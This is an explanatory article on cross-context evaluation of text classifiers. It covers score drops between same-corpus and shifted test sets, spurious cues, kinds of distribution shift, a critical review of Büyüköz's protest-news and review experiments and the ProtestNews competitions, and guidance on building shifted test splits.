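# Cross-context tests for text classifiers: measuring score drops and finding spurious cues

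## What a cross-context test compares

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and ordinary mail, or news of protests and other news. Developers usually build one by supervised learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the program to match the labels people have given a set of training texts. They then score it on texts from the same collection that they held back from training. In a cross-context test, the tester also scores the same classifier, with no further training, on texts for the same task from another country, topic, period or kind of publication, and compares the two scores.

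In the master's thesis *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations for Text Classification*, which covers protest news and product reviews, Büyüköz (2020) calls the two settings the null context and the cross-context. The null context is a test set from the same corpus as the training data, and the cross-context is a test set from a different corpus. "Null" means that the context does not change; the texts themselves are complete.

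*Overview of CLEF 2019 Lab ProtestNews* (Hürriyetoğlu, Yörük and colleagues, 2019) had already used the second term for a competition in which teams trained systems on English-language local news from India to decide whether an article reports a protest, then ran them on news from India and from China. One team's neural network and the organisers' linear baseline both scored 0.83 on the Indian articles. The difference between them appeared only on the Chinese articles, where the network scored 0.65 and the baseline 0.49.

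Testing in a deliberately different context is an older idea. In the early 1990s Turney, in *Exploiting Context When Learning to Classify*, trained classifiers to recognise aircraft engine faults from readings taken in warm weather, tested them on readings from cool weather, and then swapped the two. With no correction for the weather, the better of two methods assigned 42% of readings to the correct class out of eight, and a correction raised this to 57%. But Turney gives no score for training and testing in the same season, the kind of baseline a null context score provides, so one can't tell how much of the difficulty came from the weather and how much from the engines.

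### A detector that has learned place names

Suppose a newspaper in a port city supplies all the training articles for a protest detector. (The city and all the numbers here are invented.) In the years covered, most protests took place in Dock Square, and a small party called Harbour Front organised them. The paper seldom mentions either outside its protest coverage. An algorithm trained to reduce its errors on these articles will give weight to words such as "marched" and "demanded", but also to "Dock Square" and "Harbour Front". Training doesn't penalise reliance on the names, because they do predict the label in this newspaper.

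The detector works well on held-out articles from the same newspaper, since the protests there are also in Dock Square. In a newspaper from another country, crowds gather outside a cathedral and trade unions organize the protests, so the names the detector learned never appear. It still catches articles with enough words like "march" and "demand", but misses most of the rest.

A confusion table sets the true classes against the detector's answers. Each test set below has 200 articles, of which 40 report protests.

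| | Null context: answered "protest" | Null context: answered "other" | Cross-context: answered "protest" | Cross-context: answered "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest articles | 36 | 4 | 12 | 28 |
| Other articles | 9 | 151 | 8 | 152 |

Precision is the share of the detector's "protest" answers that are right. In the null context it is 36 out of 45, or 0.80. Recall is the share of real protest articles that the detector finds, which is 36 out of 40, or 0.90, in the null context. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is closer to the lower value than an ordinary average would be. In the null context it is 0.847. In the cross-context, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.30 and F1 is 0.40.

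Those figures are for the protest class. Treating "other" as the class to find gives an F1 of 0.959 in the null context and 0.894 in the cross-context. Macro-F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, so each class counts equally however many articles it has. It falls from 0.903 to 0.647 between the two contexts.

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, falls from 93.5% to 82%, which would have made the failure look mild. A detector that always answered "other" would get 80% accuracy on either set, but a macro-F1 of only 0.44. This is why Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues chose macro-F1 for their competition, where protest articles were a minority, and why Büyüköz also made it the main measure.

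The example resembles the real data. A sample Indian article in Büyüköz's study names the Communist Party of India (Marxist), a homestay in Padil and the "Goonda Act" ("goonda" means a hired criminal in the Indian subcontinent). A sample Chinese article in the same study names Wuhan, Xinhua and the Bank of China. Learning the names in the first article would not help a detector classify the second.

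### Cues, and what makes one spurious

A cue is any feature of the input that a classifier uses to predict the label. "Marched" and "Dock Square" are both cues for the detector above. A spurious cue, such as "Dock Square", predicts the label in the training data but does not do so reliably outside it. Researchers disagree about how unreliable a cue must be to count as spurious. Many papers call spurious cues shortcuts.

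A lexical cue is a particular word or phrase, while a topical cue is what the text is about and is spread over many words. If most of the port city's protests concerned dockers' wages, the detector may treat any talk of cargo, shifts and pay as a sign of protest and raise false alarms on ordinary shipping news. Either kind of cue can be sound or spurious, and "marched" is an example of a sound lexical cue.

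Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found both a lexical and a topical cue in a widely used collection for training fake-news detectors. The collection combines 21,417 genuine articles from a single newswire with 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The lexical cue is the word "Reuters", which occurs in 99.21% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The topical cue is in a subject field attached to each article. A classifier given only this field reached a perfect F1 of 1.000 because the two classes share no subject labels. This is surely due in part to naming, since one class has "politicsNews" and the other has "politics", but subjects such as world news do belong to only one class.

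In practice, a tester can delete a word much more easily than a topic or a style. Verma's classifier lost only 1.21 points of F1 after the subject field, the agency's name and the duplicate articles were removed, and it still scored 0.926 without the 1,000 single words it weighted most heavily. Verma attributes the remaining performance to editorial style.

How does a cue come to predict a label that it has no real connection with? Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, distinguish three routes:

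- The label itself can generate the cue. Crowd workers whom researchers asked to write a sentence contradicting another one often just put in a "not" or a "never", as *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on changing data, recounts. Negation then became a cue for "contradiction".
- A common cause can produce both. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, describe clinical notes from several hospitals, where one site has its own acronym and also an unusual share of patients with the outcome of interest. The acronym predicts the outcome only through the site.
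- The rule for selecting texts can favour cases where cue and label coincide. An archivist who looked for protest articles by searching for "Dock Square" would create such a link even if the city had protests everywhere.

Ordinary training does not favor the valid cue over the spurious one in any of these cases. Verma argues that the algorithm will use the spurious cue if it is easier to learn, and that neither a larger model nor more data of the same kind removes the problem.

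### Three ways in which the data can change

Statisticians describe a corpus as a sample from a joint distribution P(X, Y), the probability of meeting a text X together with a label Y. Any difference between the joint distributions in training and in testing is a distribution shift. One can split the joint distribution in two equivalent ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(X) is the probability of each text, and P(Y) is the probability of each class. P(Y | X) is the probability of a label given a text, and P(X | Y) is the probability of a text given its class. The three usual kinds of shift differ in which of these probabilities change.

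In covariate shift, the texts change but the correct label for any given text stays the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of Twitter raising its limit from 140 to 280 characters in 2017. A classifier of opinions about a politician then began to receive longer tweets, both favourable and unfavourable, but a tweet's length made neither opinion more likely. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) reports that covariate shift harmed a classifier of toxic online comments. Statistical tests identified a subgroup, at least 5% of the data, on which accuracy fell by more than 5% because the comments had changed. There was no evidence of harm from a change in how comments related to labels. Comments in the subgroup dealt more with politics, society, race and identity, which may explain the fall.

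In label shift, or prior probability shift, the class proportions change while the texts within each class look as they did before. Suppose the port city has a quiet year and protests make up 5% of the paper's articles, down from 20%, but protest reports read as they used to. With the same recall and false alarm rate as before, the detector would find 9 of the 10 protest articles in a set of 200 and raise about 11 false alarms on the rest. Precision would drop from 0.80 to 0.45, although the detector would be no worse at telling protest articles from others. Because the two ways of splitting P(X, Y) must agree, a change in P(Y) with P(X | Y) fixed also changes P(Y | X) for texts that could belong to either class. For example, an ambiguous article is less likely to be about a protest in a year with few protests.

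In concept shift, the correct label for the same text changes from one context to another. The 2022 review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* gives the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara.

The same name can refer to different shifts, so the formula is a more reliable guide. That review uses "label shift" for a change in P(Y | X), while the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses it for a change in class proportions, as most of the literature does. Real corpora tend to change in several of these ways at once.

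A spurious cue involves a change in the relation of text to label, but only for the part of the text that holds the cue. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, a study of image classifiers, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) give a definition that also applies to text. They split the input into core features, whose probability given the label is the same in training and testing, and spurious features, whose probability given the label changes. If 30 of the 40 protest articles at home name Dock Square and none abroad do, the probability of that name given the protest label falls from 0.75 to zero, while "marched" may appear in protest articles about as often as before.

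A person reading the whole article would give it the same label in either country. If X is the whole text, P(Y | X) is therefore unchanged, and the change counts as covariate shift. For this reason, the 2022 review puts challenge sets under covariate shift. Researchers construct these sets so that a suspected spurious cue leads to the wrong answer. Tan and colleagues classify spurious correlation by a change in the relation between the label and a background attribute, such as the hospital. The two classifications are compatible because the first concerns the full text and the second concerns something that only part of the text reflects.

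### Two other uses of "null context"

The phrase "null context", or something close to it, may appear in work on partial-input baselines. These are classifiers that receive only part of the input, to show that one can guess the label without the rest. The standard case is natural language inference, where the task is to say whether one sentence, the premise, supports or contradicts another, the hypothesis. Classifiers given only the hypothesis still learned to give correct answers from its word choice and grammar. Someone might well call the missing premise a null context. Verma's subject-only classifier is similar to these baselines. They all remove part of each text and stay within one corpus, whereas the null context of a cross-context test leaves every text whole.

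The phrase can also refer to a way of calibrating language models. Before using a prompt to classify text, a user may send it with a content-free placeholder, such as "N/A", in place of the text. If the model favours "positive" over "negative", the preference can't come from the input, so the user corrects later answers for it. This procedure measures a bias towards certain answers and doesn't compare corpora.

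### From a drop to an explanation

The drop is the null-context score minus the cross-context score. For the port-city detector, it is 0.903 − 0.647 = 0.256 in macro-F1. One might infer from this drop that the classifier relied on cues that hold only in the training corpus, and that a larger drop means heavier reliance. The reasoning is that both scores come from the same classifier doing the same task, so the score should have carried over if the classifier had relied on whatever makes an article a protest report in any country.

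That works only if nothing else of importance differs between the two test sets, and usually something does. When Verma tested a fake-news classifier on new subjects, F1 fell by about 18 points, and Verma attributes most of the fall to changed class proportions and a badly placed decision threshold. The explanations to exclude before blaming spurious cues are these:

- The positive class is rarer or more common in the new set.
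- The decision threshold, the level of confidence above which the classifier answers "protest", suits the old corpus and not the new one.
- The people who labelled the two sets worked from different definitions.
- The new texts are harder, and a classifier trained on them would do badly as well.
- Sound cues take an unfamiliar form, as when another country's press has its own words for a strike or a march.
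- The software cuts long texts short. One model in Büyüköz's study mislabelled a Chinese article after losing the part that contained the word "protest".
- The null-context score is too high, because some test texts are also in the training data. In Verma's corpus a careless split would put 19.4% of the test articles in both.
- The difference is chance. Büyüköz's Chinese test set has 1,800 articles but only 90 about protests, so a handful of answers can move the F1 of that class noticeably.

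## The protest-news and product-review experiments

Political scientists who study protest across countries want counts they can compare, but there are too many newspapers to read them all. This problem led to the ProtestNews competition, held in 2019 at CLEF, the Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum. Büyüköz took the Indian and Chinese articles for the thesis from this competition, so the competition's rules are relevant to the thesis too.

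To count as protest news, an article had to report at least one protest that had happened or was still going on. CLEF's published rules for the competition did not count a threat to protest or an open letter from a single person as a protest. Teams received 3,429 labelled Indian articles for training and 456 for choosing settings. Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues scored the systems on 686 further Indian articles and 1,800 Chinese ones.

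The teams never saw the labels of either test set. They could upload as many sets of answers as they liked, but the organisers revealed scores only at the end of each of three rounds, and only for a team's last upload. A team therefore saw its Chinese score only twice before the final round. If teams could have checked their scores without limit, they could have kept whatever changes happened to help on the Chinese articles, and those articles would gradually have come to serve as training data.

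Fifty-eight teams registered and twelve sent in results. The table gives the macro-F1 on whole articles for six teams and the organisers' baseline. The relative drops are calculated from the published scores, which have only two decimals.

| System | Method | India | China | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LevelUp Research | Recurrent network trained on several tasks at once | 0.83 | 0.65 | 22% |
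| ASafaya | Recurrent network | 0.81 | 0.63 | 22% |
| PrettyCrocodile | Network using ELMo word representations | 0.79 | 0.60 | 24% |
| Provos_RUG | Stack of logistic regressions | 0.80 | 0.59 | 26% |
| GS | Several word representations combined | 0.78 | 0.56 | 28% |
| Be-LISI | Logistic regression with related words added | 0.76 | 0.50 | 34% |
| Organisers' baseline | Linear support vector machine | 0.83 | 0.49 | 41% |

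For their baseline, the organisers tried nine standard algorithms and kept the one that did best on the Indian development articles. It tied for first place on the Indian test set but came behind all six of these teams on the Chinese one. Its macro-F1 on the Chinese set was 0.49, about the same as the 0.487 that a program would get by labelling every article "other".

CIC-NLP, one of the weaker teams, lost only 15%, less than the winner did. But its score was already low, and fell from 0.59 to 0.50.

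The competition also had a task in which systems had to pick out single sentences that mention a protest event. PrettyCrocodile's score fell only from 0.65 to 0.64 on this task, although it had lost a quarter of its score on whole articles from the same two countries. The baseline's score fell from 0.58 to 0.20.

### The design of Büyüköz's study

Büyüköz kept the article task unchanged and added a second, which classifies single sentences from reviews as positive or negative. The classifiers train on film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes, and the cross-context set consists of customer reviews of products.

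| | Training | Development | Null context | Cross-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest news: articles | 3,430 | 457 | 687 | 1,800 |
| Protest news: share reporting protests | 22% | 22% | 22% | 5% |
| Reviews: sentences | 7,974 | 1,088 | 1,600 | 3,771 |
| Reviews: share positive | 50% | 50% | 50% | 64% |

(The thesis counts one article more than the organisers do in each of the Indian sets.)

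The protest articles average 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the review sentences about 20. The Indian articles come from four newspapers, including the *Times of India* and *The Hindu*, and the Chinese ones from the *People's Daily* and the *South China Morning Post*. Moving from the Indian to the Chinese articles therefore changes the publications as well as the country, and protests become much rarer.

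The labelling was more uniform. Graduate students in politics and sociology worked in pairs, with each member labelling the same articles separately. A supervisor settled their disagreements and checked a tenth of the labels they agreed on. The students used the same manual for both countries, so a shift in the definition of "protest" is less likely to explain the drop, although two people may still read the manual differently when the politics are unfamiliar.

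Büyüköz compared these models:

- Multinomial naive Bayes counts the words in a text, ignores their order, and adds up how strongly each word points to one class or the other.
- A linear support vector machine also ignores word order and learns one weight per word. Its input gives extra importance to words that few texts contain.
- ELMo reads a text forwards and backwards with recurrent layers, which process one word after another. It turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. Its developers had trained it to predict words in a corpus called the One Billion Word Benchmark.
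- BERT is a transformer, a network in which every word can draw directly on every other word however far apart they are. Its developers trained it to guess words that they had hidden from it.
- DistilBERT is a smaller copy of BERT with half the layers. Its developers trained it on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, partly by having it reproduce BERT's own probabilities. It has 66 million parameters (adjustable numbers), against ELMo's 93.6 million.

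ELMo, BERT and DistilBERT only supply representations, so Büyüköz put a small classifier on top of each, either a feed-forward network or a BiLSTM (a recurrent network that reads in both directions). Büyüköz either froze the large model and trained only the classifier, or trained the large model's parameters too (fine-tuning), which makes four versions of each model. Büyüköz chose the settings on the null-context development data and ran every neural version with five random seeds, or starting points. The published scores are averages of the five runs.

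The classifiers received at most the first 256 tokens of an article. Fine-tuned ELMo needed too much memory at that length, so Büyüköz limited it to 150 tokens and also ran the other models at 150 to match.

### Protest news

The table gives macro-F1, then F1 for the protest class alone. "Fine-tuned" is the thesis's label, but there is reason to doubt that BERT and DistilBERT were fine-tuned.

| Model | Tokens | India | China | Relative drop | Protest class, India | Protest class, China | Relative drop, protest class |
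|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 256 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 19% | 0.67 | 0.30 | 55% |
| Naive Bayes | 256 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 9% | 0.71 | 0.49 | 31% |
| ELMo, frozen | 256 | 0.836 | 0.752 | 10% | 0.748 | 0.526 | 29.6% |
| DistilBERT, frozen | 256 | 0.838 | 0.768 | 8.2% | 0.750 | 0.560 | 25.2% |
| ELMo, frozen, BiLSTM | 256 | 0.816 | 0.724 | 11.2% | 0.722 | 0.476 | 34% |
| DistilBERT, frozen, BiLSTM | 256 | 0.842 | 0.784 | 7% | 0.764 | 0.590 | 23% |
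| ELMo, frozen | 150 | 0.814 | 0.766 | 5.8% | 0.708 | 0.552 | 21.8% |
| DistilBERT, frozen | 150 | 0.804 | 0.754 | 6.2% | 0.702 | 0.530 | 24.8% |
| BERT, frozen | 150 | 0.808 | 0.690 | 14.8% | 0.700 | 0.410 | 41.4% |
| ELMo, fine-tuned | 150 | 0.830 | 0.722 | 12.8% | 0.740 | 0.470 | 36.4% |
| DistilBERT, "fine-tuned" | 150 | 0.800 | 0.710 | 11% | 0.690 | 0.456 | 33.8% |

All of the loss is in the protest class. Frozen DistilBERT at 256 tokens drops from an F1 of 0.750 to 0.560 on protests, while the macro-F1 in the table implies that its F1 on other articles rose from about 0.93 to 0.98. Part of this change comes from the rarity of protests in the Chinese set, because other articles are easier to get right when they make up 95% of the test set.

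Büyüköz concludes that DistilBERT is more robust than ELMo in cross-context tests, and suggests that it is better at transferring general knowledge of meaning to new domains. *Analyzing ELMo and DistilBERT on Socio-political News Classification* (Büyüköz, Hürriyetoğlu and Özgür, 2020), the workshop paper drawn from the thesis, makes the same two claims. The protest-news experiments provide little evidence for either claim.

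The main comparison is between the two frozen models at 256 tokens, which scored 0.768 and 0.752 on China. The standard deviation over the five seeds was 0.011 for DistilBERT and 0.013 for ELMo, so a gap of 0.016 is not much. Büyüköz ran a randomisation test, which swaps two models' answers on randomly chosen articles many times over and counts how often a gap as large as the real one turns up. For macro-F1 on China the result was p = 0.38, and for the relative drop p = 0.59. Neither is anywhere near significance. (The workshop paper prints the same two figures but assigns them to the Indian and the Chinese scores.)

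For the protest class alone, the same test gave p = 0.007 on China and p = 0.005 for the drop, both below the thesis's threshold of 0.025. This difference is less visible in macro-F1 because that score also averages in the other class, where the two models are nearly equal.

However, these p-values are weaker evidence than they look. Five runs of each model give 25 pairs to test, and Büyüköz combined the 25 p-values by their harmonic mean, which small values dominate. If 24 pairs gave p = 0.5 and one gave 0.001, the harmonic mean would be 0.024, just low enough for significance, even though 24 of the 25 comparisons showed no significant difference.

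A second test, McNemar's, checks whether the articles that only one of the two models classifies correctly are split evenly between the models. It showed no sign of an imbalance over all the Chinese articles (p = 0.51) but a very strong sign of one for the protest class (p = 0.0000028). If DistilBERT finds more of the protests without making noticeably fewer errors overall, it probably also raises more false alarms. It may just label articles "protest" more readily than ELMo does, and a different decision threshold might have made ELMo find more protests too.

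Which model scores higher also depends on how much text they get. At 150 tokens, frozen ELMo outscored DistilBERT on China, 0.766 to 0.754, and had the smaller drop. Averaged over all four versions at that length, ELMo led on both test sets (0.820 to 0.810 on India and 0.733 to 0.728 on China), though DistilBERT's average relative drop was slightly smaller, at 10.0% against 10.6%. Frozen ELMo scored higher on China with 150 tokens than with 256.

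At 150 tokens, BERT averaged 0.712 on China and DistilBERT averaged 0.728, even though DistilBERT's developers built it to imitate BERT. The frozen version of BERT scored lower still, at 0.690.

### A problem with the fine-tuned scores

The thesis reports identical scores, including the standard deviations over the five seeds, for the frozen and fine-tuned versions of three models: BERT with a BiLSTM on protest news, BERT with the simple network on reviews, and DistilBERT with a BiLSTM on reviews. These are also the only three of the ten frozen and fine-tuned pairs of BERT and DistilBERT for which the search picked identical settings.

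Real fine-tuning would almost certainly have changed at least one of these numbers. Most likely, the parameters of BERT and DistilBERT never changed, and their "fine-tuned" rows are extra runs of the frozen models with different settings. The training times fit this explanation, since fine-tuning on reviews increased ELMo's time from 533 to 1,484 seconds but DistilBERT's only from 228 to 246.

If this is right, the thesis doesn't compare fine-tuned ELMo with fine-tuned DistilBERT, but it does accidentally show how much the settings matter. DistilBERT at 150 tokens scored 0.754 on China in the frozen row and 0.710 in the fine-tuned row. That gap of 0.044 is nearly three times the gap between DistilBERT and ELMo in the main comparison.

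### Naive Bayes against the neural models

Büyüköz also concludes that both neural models generalise better than the two baselines. The table shows this clearly for the support vector machine, but the evidence is weaker for naive Bayes, which scored 0.73 on China with a relative drop of 9%, compared with 10% for the best ELMo version. The macro-F1 scores of naive Bayes and ELMo didn't differ significantly on China (p = 0.54), and ELMo was significantly better only on the protest class. Naive Bayes also trained in 12 seconds, while ELMo took 1,690 seconds on average.

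Both baselines ignore word order, yet one's score dropped by 9% and the other's by 19%. So the ability to read words in context can't determine the size of the drop here.

In the 2019 competition, the organisers' support vector machine scored 0.49 on the Chinese articles. Büyüköz's support vector machine, which used the same training articles, scored 0.64 on China but slightly lower than theirs on India, 0.79 against 0.83. Naive Bayes would have beaten every team in the competition on China. The organisers included it among their nine candidates but chose another algorithm because that one scored higher on the Indian articles, so selecting by the null-context score may have led them to miss the better baseline for China.

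Büyüköz reports that frozen DistilBERT set a new record on the Chinese articles, raising it from 0.65 to 0.768. The improvement is large, but the conditions were easier than those for the competing teams, which had only three scored rounds. The thesis gives Chinese scores for 18 neural versions, and Büyüköz used test scores to choose the "best" versions for the significance tests.

### Product reviews

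The case for DistilBERT is stronger on product reviews. The scores below are macro-F1. All models read up to 60 tokens, which is enough for nearly every sentence.

| Model | Film reviews | Customer reviews | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.78 | 0.57 | 27% |
| Support vector machine | 0.77 | 0.62 | 19% |
| ELMo, frozen | 0.780 | 0.636 | 18.4% |
| ELMo, fine-tuned | 0.762 | 0.690 | 9.6% |
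| ELMo, frozen, BiLSTM | 0.790 | 0.670 | 15.2% |
| ELMo, fine-tuned, BiLSTM | 0.782 | 0.674 | 13.8% |
| DistilBERT, frozen | 0.790 | 0.668 | 15.4% |
| DistilBERT, "fine-tuned" | 0.790 | 0.680 | 14.2% |
| DistilBERT, BiLSTM (both versions) | 0.800 | 0.702 | 12.4% |
| BERT (both versions) | 0.806 | 0.750 | 7% |
| BERT, frozen, BiLSTM | 0.820 | 0.718 | 12.6% |
| BERT, "fine-tuned", BiLSTM | 0.826 | 0.756 | 8.6% |

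DistilBERT outperforms ELMo on customer reviews in three of the four matched pairs, and the difference was significant in the randomisation test on the selected versions (p = 0.008, after leaving out pairs with a p-value of zero). The exception is fine-tuned ELMo with the simple network, which has the smallest relative drop of any ELMo or DistilBERT version but also the lowest score on film reviews.

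The test on the relative drop is less convincing. Its two-tailed p-value was 0.06, above the significance threshold. Büyüköz then ran a one-tailed test, got 0.02 and counted the result as significant, despite having written in the thesis that a one-tailed test makes sense only after the two-tailed one has succeeded. The test also used frozen ELMo with a BiLSTM, which drops by 15.2%. Fine-tuned ELMo drops by 9.6%, which is less than DistilBERT does.

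The models' rankings on protest news do not carry over to product reviews. BERT trailed DistilBERT on protest news but is clearly ahead on product reviews. It averaged 0.744 on customer reviews against DistilBERT's 0.688, and the difference between the best versions of the two models was significant on both test sets and for the drop. Naive Bayes had one of the smaller drops on protest news but the largest on reviews.

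Customer reviews are probably hard for a classifier trained on film reviews because people praise and criticize products and films for different things. In the data, a typical negative film sentence calls a film too slow and too shallow, while a typical positive product sentence says the product "worked great", which critics rarely say of a film. This explanation is a guess from two examples, and Büyüköz did not test which words the classifiers relied on.

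### What the thesis leaves open

Büyüköz acknowledges most of the gaps. He or she asks whether DistilBERT would still look better on protest news if the classes were balanced, but does not answer the question. The two models were also pretrained on different corpora, so the study compares combinations of model and pretraining text. Büyüköz says the results might have been completely different with other corpora.

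The two models also differ in smaller ways. Unlike ELMo, the DistilBERT model ignores capital letters, which could matter for a task full of proper names. DistilBERT is also at a disadvantage because it splits rare words into pieces, so its 256 tokens cover less of an article than ELMo's 256 full words.

One explanation in the thesis for DistilBERT's advantage is that transformers track distant words better than recurrent networks do. The protest results are partly consistent with this, since every DistilBERT version scored higher on the China data with the longer text and frozen ELMo did not. But DistilBERT's clearest win came on review sentences of about 20 tokens, where no two words are far apart.

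The largest gap is that Büyüköz recorded how much each model's score dropped but never examined which cues the models had learned from the Indian articles. The drop could come from names such as the Communist Party of India (Marxist), from the style of the newspapers, or from something else. Büyüköz explains only one individual error, the Chinese article in which the word "protest" came after the cut-off, and that error did not involve a spurious cue. Büyüköz leaves examining the cues to future research, suggesting reading through the protest articles the models identified and those they missed, and displaying the models' internal weights to see what they attend to.

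### Later rounds of the competition

The organisers continued the series with two papers. *Cross-context News Corpus for Protest Events related Knowledge Base Construction* (Hürriyetoğlu, Yörük and colleagues, 2020) described an English-language corpus from several countries with labels on articles, sentences and single words. *Random sampling in corpus design* (Duruşan, Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues, 2021) found that randomly sampling newspaper archives worked better than the usual keyword search for collecting training articles for use across countries.

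From 2021 the competition ran at a workshop called CASE and tested classifiers across languages instead of countries. The training articles were in English, Portuguese and Spanish, and Hindi appeared only in the test. The workshop's report, *Challenges and Applications of Automated Extraction of Socio-political Events from Text (2021)*, records 238 submissions from 13 teams for the protest-news task, which had four subtasks. *Extended Multilingual Protest News Detection* (Hürriyetoğlu, Uca and colleagues, 2022) describes the next year's round, which added Turkish, Urdu and Mandarin, again with no training articles in the new languages.

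| Test language | Training articles in this language? | Test articles | Best macro-F1, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 3,870 | 0.825 |
| Portuguese | Yes | 670 | 0.801 |
| Spanish | Yes | 399 | 0.750 |
| Hindi | No | 267 | 0.808 |
| Turkish | No | 300 | 0.841 |
| Urdu | No | 299 | 0.797 |
| Mandarin | No | 300 | 0.834 |

The best systems did as well on the new languages as on the old ones, with scores of 0.841 on Turkish and 0.825 on English. Most of them used models pretrained on many languages, and several teams combined models. The test sets differ in difficulty, and nobody knows what a system trained on Turkish articles would have scored on the Turkish set, so we can't conclude from these scores that the drop was negative or that the cross-context problem had gone away by 2022.

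The 2019 pattern also appeared among individual teams. CEIA-NLP and NSUT-NLP scored 0.808 and 0.806 on English, but 0.782 and 0.567 on Hindi. CEIA-NLP had fine-tuned a multilingual model on all the training data, while NSUT-NLP had used a different multilingual model and added machine translations of the training articles.

Comparing scores within one language is more telling. The 2022 test sets for English, Portuguese and Spanish contain the 2021 sets plus new articles from another collection, all labeled using the same manual. Four teams have scores on both the old and the extended sets, and all four scored lower on the extended set in every language, by between 0.006 and 0.086. The teams may not have submitted identical systems both times, and the new articles may be harder. Still, the drops in all twelve comparisons suggest that a change of source alone can lower scores, even when the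 language stays the same.

### Large language models

Researchers looking for protests in news now often describe the task to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. If they give it no examples, there is no training country, so the null context has no obvious counterpart. The model's developers may also have trained it on the newspapers used in the test.

Such a prompt has to convey what a protest is, but experts disagree about that. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, compared the definitions in four established codebooks, the manuals human coders use to label events. One requires at least three participants, while another sets no minimum. Two count labour strikes as protests in some form, one excludes them, and the fourth leaves them out for lack of resources. A sentence about angry youths smashing shop windows describes a protest under some of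 these codebooks but not others.

Human annotators ask about unclear cases, so the researcher has to decide how to label them. A language model will produce plausible labels from the single word "protest", so nothing prompts the researcher to decide. Halterman and Keith call this silent failure, and their simulations indicate that a more accurate model doesn't remove the resulting bias if the definition in the prompt is incomplete. The ProtestNews manual drew on two of the four codebooks and added its own rules. If a language model did badly on the Chinese articles, a tester would first have to check that it was applying the same definition of protest as the people who labelled them.

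*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune? (2026)* shows how much this can matter, though for types of attack rather than protests. On bombings, Gemini 3 Flash with no examples reached an F1 of 0.95, and ConfliBERT, a fine-tuned relative of BERT, reached 0.96. Words such as "explosion" make these reports easy to identify. On the class "Unknown", three language models scored between 0.03 and 0.09, while ConfliBERT scored 0.65. The word "unknown" doesn't indicate when human coders gave up on classifying a report, but ConfliBERT was trained on their decisions.

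*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring? (2026)* comes closer to the ProtestNews task. It has language models sort event descriptions into six classes, with separate classes for protests and riots. One version of the prompt includes solved examples from data on Cameroon and Nigeria. Such examples give the model some of the local names and phrasing, so a cross-context test would have to draw them from a country outside the test set. No one seems to have run a comparison of this kind on the Indian and Chinese articles with a current language model and the original manual in the prompt.

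## Choosing and building the shifted test set

Büyüköz used test sets that already existed, so the move from Indian to Chinese articles changed several things at once. A tester who builds a new cross-context set has more say over what changes. The steps, in order, are:

1. Name the suspected cue. For the port-city detector, it is the pair of names "Dock Square" and "Harbour Front".
2. Choose a split that breaks the cue, so that it no longer predicts the label in the test set.
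3. Hold the task and the labelling rules fixed. Annotators should use the same manual for both test sets, and ideally the same people should label both.
4. Remove any overlap, including near-copies, between the training texts and either test set.
5. Record what else changed, such as text length, prevalence and period.

Skipping the first step and looking for a cue only after the score has fallen is unreliable, because almost any shift changes dozens of things, and at least one of them will look like a plausible cause of the drop.

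Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, give a recipe for the second step that was developed for images but applies equally to text. The tester begins with extra information C about each example, such as its date, its source or a list of what it contains. A rule φ returns 1 for the values of C that count as out of context and 0 for the rest. The tester keeps only the examples where φ = 1 in the test set, and may also restrict the training set to those where φ = 0. For a collection of wildlife photographs, Madras and Zemel set φ = 1 for any camera outside the first 245. For the port city, φ = 1 could mean that an article names neither Dock Square nor Harbour Front. Leaving some of these articles in the training set makes the test easier, because the algorithm can learn from a few protests elsewhere in the city.

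The third and fourth steps need the most care when the two test sets come from separately published datasets. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, merged 36 English hate-speech datasets, many of them from the same platforms, and removed 25,147 duplicates, or 3.73% of the training examples. Someone who trained on one of these datasets and tested on another might therefore be testing partly on training posts. In 75 cases, the label was hateful or offensive in one dataset and harmless in another. This small count is a poor guide to how far the datasets' definitions differ, because it covers only texts that two datasets happened to share. News datasets can also overlap, since two newspapers may print the same agency report.

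### What each split breaks

| Split | Cues it breaks | Cues it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Almost none (this is the null context) | Names, topics and house style |
| By keyword | The listed words and phrases | Unlisted words, broader topic, style |
| By topic | Subject matter and its vocabulary | House style, and names that occur across topics |
| By source or author | House style, standard phrases, personal habits | Topics and local names that the sources share |
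| By time | Passing events and people briefly in the news | Lasting names, recurring topics, house style |
| By country | Local names and institutions, often house style too | Conventions of news writing, wording from international agencies |
| Whole dataset | Often several of the above, and the collectors' way of finding texts | Habits common to both collections, such as the same platform or search terms |

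A sensible-looking split can leave the cue in the test set. A time split could use next year's articles from the port city's newspaper, but the protests would still be in Dock Square. A source split could use a second newspaper in the same city, but its reporters would name the square too. The score would probably drop only slightly in both cases, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the detector had learned what a protest is.

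A whole-dataset split changes so much that the tester can't tell which change lowered the score, and it often changes the definition of the label too. It is still useful for detecting that a problem exists, and developers of safety classifiers often leave out one dataset at a time for this purpose.

### A split with no shared keywords

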